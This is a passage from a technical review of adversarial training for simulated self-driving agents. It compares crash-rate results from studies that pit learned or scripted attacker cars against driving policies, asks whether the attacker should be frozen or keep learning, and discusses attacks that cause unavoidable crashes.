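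From the start, Doreste and colleagues trained their victim on a two-lane highway behind a car that followed hand-written rules. The victim used DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that estimates the value of each available action and normally takes the best one. The team trained ten versions, which crashed in 1% of test episodes on average, and kept the best. They then trained ten attackers, each starting from a copy of the victim's network. The attackers made the victim crash in 90% to 100% of episodes, and in 95% on average. A car that chose its actions at random caused crashes in 39%.

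The ten victims retrained against the most successful of the ten attackers all had a crash rate of 0.0 in tests of 20,000 episodes each. Their starting rate was close to 100%, above the average of 95%, because this attacker was the strongest. In the last 100 episodes of retraining, the victims still crashed 2% to 28% of the time, probably because DQN tries random actions while it learns.

This is the largest reduction in any of the studies, and with ten repetitions it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the victims faced the same attacker in testing as in training. Doreste and colleagues report no tests of the retrained victims against the nine other attackers they had available, in ordinary traffic, or behind the random car. The entire reduction could come from the victims' habit of driving slowly behind the car in front. The best retrained victim never overtook in the 100 episodes that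 Doreste and colleagues examined more closely.

Two later studies use the same two phases but report little about crashes. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) trained attackers for a simulated highway. An attacker earned 1 point if only the victim crashed, 0.5 if both did and −1 if only the attacker did, so it scored highest by making the victim hit another vehicle. The team then trained a PPO victim among the finished attackers. Over 100 test runs, this victim earned more reward and drove for longer than one trained among rule-following cars. Longer runs suggest fewer or later crashes, but the team reports no crash rate.

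Reward is a poor substitute for a crash rate. *Adv-BMT* (2025) compares agents trained on collision scenes from several generators. In attacked scenes, the agent trained with the STRIVE generator earned the highest reward among the baselines, but also had a higher crash rate, at 29%. The agents trained on Adv-BMT's scenes had the lowest crash rate under attack, but Adv-BMT also generated the attacks in that test.

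In *PCASim*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn written descriptions into highway-env scenes. They trained an attacker in these scenes with PPO, froze it and then trained the victim against it. Whenever the victim escaped, they added the encounter to their library of scenes. In the abstract, they report a 30% improvement in "obstacle-avoidance capability" but don't specify whether this is relative or in percentage points.

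### Fixed trajectories and frozen policies

The simplest alternative to a learned attacker is a *fixed trajectory*, a list of positions that the attacking car passes through at set times regardless of what the victim does. A frozen policy still reacts to the victim, because only its parameters are fixed.

Suppose an attacker and a victim each start 30 m from the point where their paths cross and drive at 10 m/s. Both would arrive after three seconds, and each would block the other's path for 0.7 seconds. If the victim slows to 7.5 m/s, it arrives after four seconds. An attacker on a fixed trajectory has gone by then, but one controlled by a frozen policy can also slow down and reach the crossing at the same time as the victim. A small change in timing can therefore save the victim from a fixed trajectory but may not work against a frozen policy.

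Fixed trajectories also have advantages. Engineers can inspect each one before training, remove those that no driver could escape and give every victim the same test. They cannot do this with a frozen policy, because it moves the attacker differently against each victim.

A scripted attack is partly reactive. In *ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024), for example, one script makes a car follow its lane until the victim comes within a certain distance, and then brake. The attack doesn't happen if the victim stays farther away, and once it starts, the script doesn't adapt if the victim swerves or slows down.

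The variety of the attacks matters too. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, agents trained on less varied attacks lost more of their performance when tested on attacks from other generators.

### Scripted attacks written with a language model

ChatScene's test includes attacks from other generators. Zhang, Xu and Li used the language model GPT-4 to describe dangerous situations, such as a pedestrian running out from behind a bus stop. Their program assembled a CARLA simulation of each from a library of code. They covered eight types of situation, including lane changes and unprotected left turns, with ten routes for each.

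The victim had learned to drive with SAC. The team fine-tuned it for 500 episodes on scenes from eight routes and tested it on scenes from the other two. They did this separately for each type of situation, which produced eight specialised victims. About 100 test scenes for each type came from ChatScene and four other generators.

The average crash rate fell from 55.9% to 4.3% after fine-tuning on ChatScene's scenes. Victims fine-tuned on scenes from rival generators crashed in 13.5% to 21.6% of tests. Zhang, Xu and Li describe these results as a 51% reduction in collisions and a further 9% reduction compared with the best rival, but both figures are percentage points. The relative reductions are 92% and 68%. In unprotected left turns, ChatScene's victim crashed in 10% of tests, while the victims trained with two of the rival generators never crashed.

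The 55.9% overstates how often the original victim would crash in a random sample of dangerous scenes, because the team kept only ChatScene simulations in which that same victim crashed. Almost any change to its driving would probably have prevented some of those crashes.

The comparison with rival generators is fairer, because all the victims started from the same policy. But about a fifth of the test scenes came from ChatScene's own generator, so its victim had trained on similar attacks. If its crash rate were 46 points lower on those scenes and the same on the rest, that would explain the whole 9.2-point lead. The main results do not give separate crash rates for each generator's scenes.

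A more serious weakness is how the reported version of the victim was chosen. Zhang, Xu and Li found that victims trained for too long learned to stop. They therefore tested the victim every 50 episodes from about the 100th, and reported the version with the lowest crash rate among those that completed more than 30% of the route. They mention no separate scenes for this choice, and picking the best of eight or nine versions on the test scenes makes the crash rate look lower than it would be on new ones. A victim can also pass the 30% threshold without getting near its destination. The scripts may have encouraged stopping, since a car that brakes only when the victim is close poses no danger to a victim that stays away.

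*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 conference paper by Liu, Guo and colleagues, uses nearly the same design. In its generator, ScenGE, a language model plans an attack by one road user. ScenGE then alters the paths of four of the ten background cars so that they leave the victim less room and block its view. The background cars follow these paths however the victim reacts. The victim crashed in 3.1% of tests after fine-tuning on ScenGE's scenes, compared with 4.3% after fine-tuning on ChatScene's.

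The crash rate after fine-tuning with ScenGE was 3.1%, which the paper mistakenly describes as a 3.1% reduction. That rate is 1.2 percentage points, or 28%, lower than with ChatScene. Liu, Guo and colleagues give no crash rate for the victim before fine-tuning, so we don't know how much ScenGE's training itself reduced it.

Even the small lead over ChatScene is doubtful. The crash rates that Liu, Guo and colleagues give for victims trained on the five rival generators match those in the ChatScene paper to the last decimal. But their measurements of how often the generators made undefended victims crash differ clearly from the original ones, with 75.1% instead of 83.1% for ChatScene. They probably copied the earlier training results without repeating the experiments, in which case the 3.1% and 4.3% may come from different test scenes. A difference of 1.2 points would also be within sampling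 error even if each method had faced 800 scenes.

### Comparisons with conventional training

None of the experiments in CARLA included a victim that received the same additional training without attacks. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2025) provide a better comparison in *LLM-attacker*. In MetaDrive, they used TD3 to train one agent on 385 recorded traffic scenes and three others on the same scenes plus attacks made from them. They tested all four on another 100 scenes, first as recorded and then with one or two attacking cars.

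The generator first selected which cars in a scene would attack. For two of the agents, it did this with code that a language model had written and repeatedly revised based on how often the attacks succeeded. For the other agent, it used a formula to select the cars whose motion most influenced the victim's safety. A traffic-forecasting network then proposed paths for the selected cars, and the generator chose the path most likely to lead to a collision.

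The program recalculates the attacking cars' paths from the victim's recent drives as the victim learns, so the set of attacks isn't fixed. But once an episode begins, those cars follow their paths without reacting.

| Training scenes | Crash rate in ordinary traffic | Crash rate with one attacker | Crash rate with two attackers | Route completion in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 22.6% | 40.3% | 45.1% | 74.5% |
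| Recorded, plus two attackers chosen by formula | 19.5% | 31.1% | 37.4% | 61.9% |
| Recorded, plus one attacker chosen by the model's code | 13.3% | 22.8% | 29.9% | 78.6% |
| Recorded, plus two attackers chosen by the model's code | 8.8% | 18.0% | 23.8% | 75.4% |

Training with two attackers chosen by the model's code reduced the crash rate by 61% in ordinary traffic, 55% in tests with one attacker and 47% in tests with two, compared with training on recorded scenes only. The agent completed about as much of its route as the agent trained without attacks, so it didn't avoid crashes by covering less ground. The agent trained with attackers chosen by formula did cover less ground. If all the routes were equally long, it crashed slightly more often per mile in ordinary traffic than the agent trained without attacks.

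The attacked tests favour the agents trained with the model's code, because the attackers in those tests were chosen with the same code. The ordinary traffic test doesn't have this bias, so the 61% reduction there is the study's strongest result. It is also good evidence that attack training can improve ordinary driving, at least for an agent that often crashes in ordinary traffic. The main uncertainty is variation between training runs. The team trained each agent only three times and describes its margins as "half of variance", which is not a standard measure. For the agent trained only on recorded scenes, the margin in ordinary traffic was 5.1 points.

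Crashes also fell in recent work on agents that learn by imitating recorded human driving instead of from reward. Two such agents, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, are *planners*, networks that turn camera images into a path for the car. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes fine-tuning both planners on generated attack scenes tailored to each one. In tests where the planner's own driving affected what happened next, crash rates fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive (a 56% relative reduction) and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive (49%), averaged over three training runs.

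The study also includes a control that most of the others lack. Fine-tuning on realistic scenes that varied the planner's own path but contained no attacker gave only a small improvement, so most of the reduction seems to depend on the attacks and not just on additional training.

Training on attack scenes that targeted no particular planner lowered SparseDrive's crash rate to 19.1%, but DiffusionDrive's rose slightly to 38.8%. Attacks may work better as training when they exploit the victim's own weaknesses, but these scenes also gave the planner a different path to imitate, the one from the original recording, which did not respond to the attacker. A planner that copies this path learns to drive as if the attacker weren't there. A victim trained by reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it finds its own response by trial and error.

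The benefit also depended on the test. In a second test, with scenes in the style of the untargeted attacks, DiffusionDrive did better after training on any of the three other sets than after training on the tailored scenes.

*CriticalScenes* (2026) reports that the crash rate of the planner SparseDrive fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, a relative reduction of 46.5%, after training on generated scenes that also included a safe response. The test was NeuroNCAP, a benchmark of photorealistic near-collisions. Another planner, UniAD, responded differently to the training. Giving SparseDrive a wider range of paths to choose from, without the new training scenes, made it less safe.

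### The studies side by side

Crash rates can't be compared across studies, even when the victim is the same. SparseDrive's crash rate before the additional training was 28.0% in one study and 52.7% in the other, although both appear to use NeuroNCAP. The table lists the studies that give crash or collision rates, and is therefore arranged by simulator or benchmark rather than by result. Each arrow compares victims within a single study.

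| Study | Simulator or benchmark, and victim | Baseline | Crash rate, baseline → attack-trained | Attacks in the test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and Marijan | CARLA, two PPO agents | Same agents before retraining | Off-road attacker: 54.8% → 8.3% and 40.5% → 7.0%; collision-seeking attacker: 19.5% → 25.6% and 9.6% → 39.3% (shares of an episode) | Same attacker as in training | Number of episodes with a crash unknown |
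| Zhang, Xu and Li | CARLA, SAC agents | Same agent before fine-tuning | 55.9% → 4.3% | Own and rival generators, new routes | Best version apparently chosen on the test scenes |
| Liu, Guo and colleagues | CARLA, SAC agents | Not given | Not given → 3.1% | New routes | Rivals' results probably copied |
| Doreste and colleagues | highway-env, DQN agent | Same agent before retraining | About 100% → 0% | Same attacker as in training | Victim may only have learned to stay slowly behind |
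| Mei, Nie and colleagues | MetaDrive, TD3 agents | Agent trained on recorded scenes | Ordinary traffic: 22.6% → 8.8%; one attacker: 40.3% → 18.0%; two attackers: 45.1% → 23.8% | Same generator, new scenes | Three training runs, unclear margins |
| *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* | NeuroNCAP, two imitation planners | Planners as released | SparseDrive: 28.0% → 12.2%; DiffusionDrive: 37.5% → 19.2% | Benchmark scenes | Rival training sets better for DiffusionDrive on another test |
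| *CriticalScenes* | NeuroNCAP, SparseDrive | SparseDrive before adaptation | 52.7% → 28.2% | Benchmark scenes | Benefit differed between planners |

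## Should the attacker stay frozen or keep learning?

A frozen attacker cannot adapt to what the victim learns in the defence phase. Doreste and colleagues' retrained victims never crashed when facing the attacker they had trained against, but a new attacker might have found another way to hit them. A small game with invented numbers shows how much it can matter whether the attacker keeps learning.

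### A game at a junction

A victim and an attacker approach a junction from different roads. The victim either goes or waits at the line. The attacker either rushes across or feints, which means slowing as if to give way and then swerving towards the spot where a waiting car would stand. The crash probabilities are:

| | Attacker rushes | Attacker feints |
|---|---|---|
| Victim goes | 80% | 10% |
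| Victim waits | 5% | 60% |

Suppose the victim initially always goes. The attack phase trains an attacker to rush, and 80% of episodes end in a crash. Engineers freeze this attacker, the victim learns to wait, and the crash rate falls to 5%, a relative reduction of 94%. But a fresh attacker trained against the new victim learns to feint, and the rate rises to 60%. If the victim trains again, it learns to go again, which lowers the rate to 10% until the next attacker learns to rush and the cycle repeats.

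The victim can escape the circle by being unpredictable. Let p be the probability that it goes. Its crash rate is then

against a rushing attacker: 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.75p

against a feinting attacker: 0.10p + 0.60(1 − p) = 0.60 − 0.50p

The first rate rises with p and the second falls, so the worse of the two is lowest where they are equal:

0.05 + 0.75p = 0.60 − 0.50p

1.25p = 0.55

p = 0.44

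At that point both rates are 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.44 = 0.38. A victim that goes 44% of the time therefore crashes in 38% of episodes whatever the attacker does. No victim can guarantee a lower rate, because an attacker that rushes 40% of the time causes crashes in 38% of episodes whether the victim goes (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.10) or waits (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.60). These two policies form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither side can do better by changing its own policy alone.

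Training against the frozen rusher never leads to this mixed policy, because the victim crashes 38% of the time against that attacker if it uses the mixed policy and 5% of the time if it always waits. A victim that always takes its highest-rated action, as DQN agents normally do in tests, cannot use the mixed policy. The lowest crash rate it can guarantee is 60%, by always waiting.

Training against several frozen attackers doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. If half of them rush and half feint, the victim crashes in 32.5% of episodes when it waits and 45% when it goes, so it learns always to wait. A new attacker can still raise its crash rate to 60%.

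Real drivers usually have more than two options. Suppose the victim can also creep forward, which leads to a crash in 15% of episodes against either attack. It would still learn to wait if trained against the frozen rusher, because waiting then leads to a crash in only 5% of episodes. If trained against the mixed group, it would learn to creep, and no new attacker could then push the crash rate above 15%. Varying the attacker is most useful when one manoeuvre works fairly well against every attacker, but training against a single attacker favours one that works well only against that attacker.

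### Overfitting to one attacker

A victim that has only learned to beat one opponent has *overfitted* to it. Gleave and colleagues found this in their simulated robot games, where they fine-tuned some victims against a trained attacker alone and others against both that attacker and a normal opponent. Fine-tuning protected a victim against the attacker it had practised with, but when they ran the same attack method again, they found a new attacker that the fine-tuned victim could not handle.

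The first attacker had won by confusing the victim with its postures, while the new one won by physically getting in its way. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that repeated fine-tuning might protect against a range of attackers. The result also means that a new attacker can succeed even when the defence has not failed. If a car crashes because an odd manoeuvre confuses it, training can fix that fault, but any driver may struggle to avoid a car that deliberately blocks the road.

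The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps, but the attackers needed only 20 million, less than 3% as many, to find a weakness. Training against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents had not protected the victims. Yet strange behaviour alone was rarely enough to beat them. In two kinds of game, opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time. A randomly driven car is therefore a poor substitute for a newly trained attacker when engineers test a defence.

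These games also contained circles like the one at the junction. The runner that could not see its opponent did better against the attacker, to which it was almost immune, but worse against a normal opponent, losing 78% of the time compared with 47% for the runner that could see.

The problem may be milder for cars, because a victim at a junction may observe little more than the other car's position, heading and speed. Gleave and colleagues' attack worked much better in games between humanoids, whose many joints give an opponent more ways to confuse a victim, than in games between simpler four-legged robots.

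### Why freeze the attacker at all?

The main reason to freeze the attacker is to give the victim a stable, single-agent learning problem. If both policies learn at once, they may keep adapting to each other in a cycle.

Freezing the attacker also saves computing time, since engineers run the attack phase only once. It makes experiments easier to repeat too, because another team can load the same attacker and run a different victim against it. If the attacker had kept changing, the team would need every version of it and the order in which the versions appeared.

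The argument for updating the attacker is that the victim's weaknesses change as it learns. Once the victim waits for rushing cars, it learns little from more practice against them, and its remaining crashes come from situations that the frozen attacker no longer creates.

In practice, the choice is mostly how long to freeze the attacker at a time. Many methods that update the attacker still hold it fixed while the victim learns, for anywhere from one episode to a whole training phase.

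### Choosing a new attack for every episode

CAT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, adapts its attacks without training an attacker. Before each episode, a traffic-forecasting network proposes 32 paths that another car in the scene could plausibly take, each with a probability. The program lays every path over the victim's five most recent drives through the same scene. If a path and a drive first overlap at step k, it sets the likelihood of a collision to 0.99ᵏ, which discounts later collisions because forecasts become less certain. The score of a path is

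P(path) × Σ P(drive) × 0.99ᵏ

where the sum covers the drives that the path would hit. The highest-scoring path becomes the attack. As the victim changes its driving, its recent drives change too, and a different path comes out on top. The network itself never learns from the victim.

Choosing an attack this way takes about 3 seconds per scene, compared with about 150 seconds for the earlier generator STRIVE. That speed made it practical to generate new attacks throughout training.

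Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent on attacks that they had generated once, before training began. This gives a direct comparison between fixed and adapted attacks:

| Training scenes | Crash rate in ordinary traffic | Crash rate under CAT's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9 ± 2.0% | 43.3 ± 1.1% |
| Attacks fixed before training | 17.2 ± 1.8% | 37.0 ± 1.7% |
| Attacks adapted during training | 13.4 ± 0.9% | 28.2 ± 1.6% |

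Training against adapted attacks reduced crashes by 22% in ordinary traffic and 24% under attack, compared with training against fixed attacks. In both tests, fixed attacks provided about 42% of the total improvement over training on recorded traffic, and adapting them provided the rest.

This probably overstates the harm of freezing an attacker like VCAT's. The fixed attacks targeted the path a human driver had taken in the recording rather than the agent. VCAT's attacker learns against the victim it will later train, so its attacks start out well aimed and lose relevance only as the victim improves.

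### Repeating the two phases

Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024), in *CRASH*, repeated the attack and defence phases five times. Their victim and attacker both used DQN and shared a two-lane road in highway-env, starting each episode in one of eight relative positions. The attacker earned a large reward for a collision and small ones for closing in on the victim. In each cycle it trained against the latest victim and was then held fixed while the victim trained against it. Each crash rate below comes from 100 test episodes:

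| Cycle | Crash rate after the attack phase | Crash rate after the defence phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 40% |
| 2 | 87% | 29% |
| 3 | 67% | 32% |
| 4 | 70% | 17% |
| 5 | 77% | 20% |

Every defence phase cut the crash rate by more than half, and every later attack phase brought it back to at least 67%. The last victim had also lost much of what it had learned against earlier attackers. It crashed in 20% of episodes against the fifth attacker but in 58% to 62% against the first four.

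To prevent this forgetting, Kulkarni and colleagues ran a second version that kept every attacker and victim in a pool and drew opponents from it at random. The crash rate, averaged over that version's five attackers, fell from 64% for the original victim to 38% for the last one. That is a drop of 26 percentage points, or 41% in relative terms, though they describe it as a 26% reduction.

Most of that improvement came from the first cycle, when the pool of attackers contained only one. The average fell from 64% to 43% after one defence phase, and the four later victims averaged 38%, 45%, 33% and 38%. Four more cycles lowered it by only about 5 points, which could easily be chance. The first cycle should be the same procedure in every version of the experiment, since each side has only one opponent, yet the retrained victims' crash rates against their own attackers were 40%, 32% and 24%.

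The pool's effect on fresh attacks is also unclear. From the second cycle on, new attackers caused crashes in 34% to 58% of episodes against the latest victim, well below the rates in the table. The victims may have been harder to hit, or the attackers may have been less specialised because they had divided their training among all the earlier victims. No sixth attacker trained against the final victim.

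A third version chose stronger opponents more often, based on chess-style ratings. Its last victim averaged 58%, slightly worse than the first victim's 56%. Concentrating on the hardest opponents can therefore lose the benefit of having a pool.

*Investigating Adversarial Policy Learning for Robust Agents in Automated Driving Highway Simulations* describes the same repeated cycle and reports that the trained victim outperformed the original agent. That comparison measures the effect of the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much the later rounds improved on the first.

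A driving agent and an attacker can also train each other when the attacker targets the sensors. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a driving agent together with an adversary that alters its observations. The adversary can attack only a limited number of times, so it has to learn when to do so. Their method, CARRL, had a collision rate of 3.67% in its default test, which they report as a 46.1% reduction compared with other methods. The result also reflects other changes, such as storing attacked and ordinary experience separately, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of a learning adversary.

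### How ADV-0 updates its attacker

The most detailed evidence on updating comes from ADV-0, a method that first appeared in March 2026. Its current paper, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), comes from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Tongji University and McGill University. ADV-0 uses the same forecasting network as CAT but also trains it. One round works as follows:

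1. The network proposes 32 paths for one car in a recorded traffic scene.
2. The program estimates the victim's return against each path by laying the path over the victim's five latest drives in that scene. It adds up progress along the route, plus 10 points for arriving and minus 10 for crashing or leaving the road.
3. It draws one path at random, favouring those with a low estimated return.
4. The attacking car follows that path, and the victim drives and learns as usual.
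5. After every five updates of the victim, the forecasting network trains on its own proposals.

In step 3, the probability of choosing a path is proportional to exp(−Ĵ/τ), where Ĵ is the victim's estimated return and τ, the *temperature*, controls how random the choice is. At the chosen τ of 0.1, lowering Ĵ by 0.1 makes a path 2.7 times as likely, and lowering it by 1 makes the path about 22,000 times as likely. Victims typically earn 40 to 50 points per episode, so unless the program rescales the estimates, it nearly always picks the most harmful path or one tied for most harmful. Temperatures close to zero and of 5 both produced worse victims.

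CAT looks only for collisions, whereas ADV-0 looks for anything that lowers the victim's return. In a test against victims that could react, attacks chosen by estimated return caused a crash in 51% of cases and another kind of failure in 21%. For attacks chosen only by likelihood of collision, the figures were 57% and 8%. The return estimates were fairly reliable, ranking 80% of clearly different pairs in the right order when checked against full simulations of 12,800 attacks.

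Step 5 adapts a technique for tuning language models on people's choices between two answers. Here the program makes the choice, and the path that leaves the victim with the lower estimated return wins. It uses only pairs whose returns differ by more than 5 points and whose paths are more than 2 metres apart. With G for the network's current probabilities, G₀ for those of a frozen copy of the original, and Y_w and Y_l for the winning and losing paths, training minimises

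−log σ(β[log(G(Y_w)/G₀(Y_w)) − log(G(Y_l)/G₀(Y_l))])

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the network makes the winning path more likely, or the losing path less likely, than the original network did. The comparison with G₀ discourages the attacker from drifting towards paths that hardly ever occur in real traffic.

ADV-0 proves that an idealised version of this game converges to a Nash equilibrium, like the 38% solution at the junction. The proof assumes that each side makes exact updates and that the victim's objective includes a term for how unusual the traffic is. The actual program uses approximate updates and omits that term, so the proof gives no guarantee about the trained victims.

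ADV-0's attacking car also follows a fixed trajectory within each episode, whereas VCAT's frozen attacker reacts to the victim. Results about updating ADV-0's attacker therefore apply only loosely to VCAT.

### Results across six algorithms and five tests

The ADV-0 team trained agents in MetaDrive on 400 recorded scenes and tested them on 100 others. They compared five training methods, each with six learning algorithms and five random seeds per algorithm, for a total of 150 agents. The agents drove through the test scenes as recorded, then under attacks generated by ADV-0, CAT, SAGE (from *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*) and a heuristic that bends another car's path into the agent's.

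| Training method | As recorded | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Heuristic attacks | Mean crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0, attacker updated | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% | 24.0 ± 2.4% |
| ADV-0, no updates | 16.7% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 25.8 ± 3.1% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 27.9 ± 3.2% |
| Heuristic attacker | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% | 28.7 ± 1.9% |
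| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% | 32.0 ± 3.6% |

Training against an attacker that kept learning produced the lowest crash rate in every test. It reduced the mean crash rate by 8 percentage points, or 25%, compared with training on recorded traffic. Training against a frozen attacker achieved about three-quarters of that reduction. Updating the attacker lowered the mean by a little under 2 points, or 7%, compared with keeping it frozen.

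The version without updates is only partly frozen, because it still chooses each attack using the victim's latest drives. The comparison therefore shows how much training the network adds beyond choosing well among its proposals. That benefit may be small, because training changed the attacks only moderately. Against a victim trained on recorded traffic, the original network's ordinary proposals caused crashes in 12.5% of scenes. Choosing the most harmful proposals raised this to 36.3%, and also training the network raised it to 40.7%.

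### Is the gain from updating real?

The margins in the last column are standard deviations between seeds, averaged over the algorithms and tests. The gap of just under 2 points is smaller than either margin, so two single runs could easily come out in the opposite order. But each mean combines 30 training runs, so it varies much less than a single run. If the runs are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 0.8 points. A gap of about 2.4 standard errors would be unlikely to arise from the choice of seeds alone.

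The benefit is very uneven, however, as the mean crash rates for each algorithm show:

| Algorithm | No updates | Attacker updated | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 23.7% | 23.5% | 0.2 |
| PPO | 25.4% | 24.8% | 0.6 |
| PPO-Lag | 25.3% | 23.6% | 1.7 |
| SAC | 24.3% | 22.5% | 1.8 |
| SAC-Lag | 24.8% | 23.9% | 0.9 |
| TD3 | 31.4% | 25.5% | 5.9 |

GRPO is a variant of PPO that compares several attempts at the same scene instead of learning a value function, and the two "Lag" versions add an adjustable penalty for safety violations. TD3 accounts for more than half of the total gain. The TD3 agents trained against a frozen attacker varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, and did worse than TD3 agents trained with CAT (28.1%), so a few bad runs may have enlarged the gap. For the other five algorithms, the average gain is 1.0 point, or about 1.5 standard errors.

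Still, all six algorithms did better with updates. If updating made no difference, that would happen by chance only once in 64 times. Updating probably helps a little on average, by an amount that depends on the algorithm. For PPO, the algorithm VCAT uses, the gain was only 0.6 points.

Variation across seeds also doesn't capture the uncertainty from using the same 100 test scenes throughout. Three of the four attack generators share a forecasting network, so the attacks were less varied than four independent methods would be. Updating the attacker reduced the crash rate by 2.2 points against the heuristic, which works differently, so the benefit was not limited to closely related attacks. Against SAGE, the reduction was only 0.7 points, and three of the six algorithms did slightly worse with updates.

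The closest thing to a test against a new attacker measured reward instead of crashes. When an updated attacker replaced the original, reward fell by 4.9% for agents trained against a frozen attacker and by 2.5% for agents trained against one that kept learning. Updating the attacker during training therefore roughly halved the reward lost to a stronger attacker.

### An attacker tuned once and then frozen

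A smaller experiment with TD3 comes closer to VCAT's design. The ADV-0 team tuned the forecasting network once against the initial victim, using as much training as the updated version received, and then left it unchanged while the victim learned:

| Training method, TD3 only | Crash rate | Route completion |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 34.4% | 67.2% |
| Attacker tuned once, then frozen | 37.8% | 71.8% |
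| Attacks chosen from recent drives, no updates | 31.4% | 69.0% |
| Attacker updated throughout | 25.5% | 74.3% |

Agents trained against the frozen attacker crashed more often than agents trained with no attacker. Updating the attacker throughout training gave a crash rate 12.3 points lower than freezing it, a relative reduction of 33%, which is the strongest result in favour of updating. The frozen attacker's higher crash rate is partly due to the agents trained against it driving further. Assuming all routes were equally long, those agents had only about 3% more crashes per mile than agents trained on recorded traffic.

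The result also comes from the algorithm that benefited most from updates, and the team give no margins for this comparison. More importantly, the initial victim had apparently not yet learned to drive, and an attacker trained against a beginner learns to exploit mistakes that soon disappear. VCAT's attacker trains against a competent driver, whose habits should change less during the defence phase, so freezing the attacker is probably less harmful.

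### The cost of updating

On two graphics cards, training an agent for a million steps took 4.0 hours with CAT, 4.5 hours with ADV-0 when the attacker was frozen, and 5.9 hours with ADV-0 when the attacker was updated. Updating the attacker added 31% to ADV-0's training time. Every agent in the main comparison trained for the same number of steps, so the comparison doesn't show whether agents trained without updates would have caught up with the extra hours of training.

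When the team continued training to two million steps, none of the five runs collapsed, with or without attacker updates. But their attacker started from a network that could already predict realistic traffic, and the frozen copy kept it close to that starting point. In preliminary experiments, they could not get a reinforcement learning attacker trained from scratch in the same recorded traffic to converge.

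For a system like VCAT, a sensible first step is to keep the attacker frozen during the defence phase and then train one new attacker against the finished victim. If crashes stay rare, there is little for another cycle to fix. If they return to their old level, engineers can train the victim against both attackers, mixed with ordinary traffic.

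## What if the attacker causes crashes that nobody could avoid?

As an attacker gets better at causing crashes, it becomes more likely to find some that no driver could have avoided. Unless its training discourages such crashes, the attacker gets as much reward for swerving into a car that has no room to escape as for exploiting a real weakness in the victim's driving. The victim learns little or nothing useful from unavoidable crashes, and they make its test results harder to interpret.

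### Why an unavoidable crash is a poor lesson

Suppose the attacker is already so close that the victim will crash whatever it does, and a crash gives a reward of −50. The value function soon predicts −50 for this state. Braking, swerving and accelerating all return −50, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't favor any of these actions over the others.

The penalty still affects earlier decisions, because the victim can avoid the state by never entering the junction. Suppose that crossing safely earns 10 points and waiting at the line until time runs out earns nothing. In a share q of episodes, an attacker that looks harmless at first hits any car that enters. Entering then earns on average

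10(1 − q) − 50q = 10 − 60q

which is worse than waiting once q exceeds one in six. If the victim could instead escape the attack by braking, and then cross late for 8 points, entering would earn 10 − 2q on average. That is better than waiting for any q, so the victim would learn to brake when the attacker appears and otherwise to keep driving.

The crash rate also cannot fall below the share of scenarios in which a crash is unavoidable. Suppose a crash is unavoidable in 20 of 100 test scenarios, and training lowers the crash rate from 60% to 30%. Crashes in the other 80 scenarios have fallen from 40 to 10, so the victim has eliminated 75% of its avoidable crashes, although the overall crash rate has only halved.

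### When is a scenario solvable?

In describing AlignADV, a training method from June 2026, Mei and colleagues call a scenario *solvable* if at least one driving policy could get through it safely. With φ′ for the attacked scenario, Π for the set of all driving policies and J(π, φ′) for the expected return of policy π in that scenario, the condition is

(7) max J(π, φ′) ≥ δ, taken over all π in Π

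where δ is the lowest return that counts as safe. Subject to this condition, the attacker tries to make the current victim's return as low as possible. The threshold has to be high enough to exclude a policy that stays safe by never setting off.

Nobody can try every policy, so Mei and colleagues use a single rule-based expert as a substitute. The expert reads the other cars' future positions from the simulator. It brakes hard if it predicts a collision from the front or side, and accelerates away from a car approaching from behind if the road ahead is clear. A scenario passes the test if the expert avoids a crash and completes at least 85% of its route.

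This test can make two kinds of mistake. The expert follows its lane and doesn't swerve around danger, so the test rejects attacks that a driver could escape only by swerving. The expert is also given the attacker's next moves, so the test accepts some attacks in which a driver without that information could not avoid a crash.

The test is simplest when the attacking car follows a fixed path, as in AlignADV. An attacker like VCAT's would react to the expert and might hit it in a different way, so engineers would have to let the expert drive against the attacker's policy, not just a recording of one attack.

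### Ways to restrain the attacker

Doreste and colleagues build the restraint into the attacker's reward. At each step, the attacker earns the victim's reward for driving fast and keeping right, without the collision penalty. While closing in on the victim, it also earns 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between them in metres. That comes to 0.1 at 9 m and 0.5 at 1 m. The attacker loses reward for pulling away. It loses less for moving sideways, because it sometimes has to change lanes to get in front of the victim. A crash adds a bonus of 10% of the driving reward collected during the episode, plus 10% of the reward for closing in if the attacker did so at every step.

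Ending the episode once the victim overtakes also prevents the attacker from ramming it from behind. Neither measure guarantees that the victim can escape, because an attacker that has driven well can still brake when the victim is too close to stop. After retraining, however, all ten victims avoided every crash with the strongest attacker, so its attacks must have been avoidable, at least by driving slowly.

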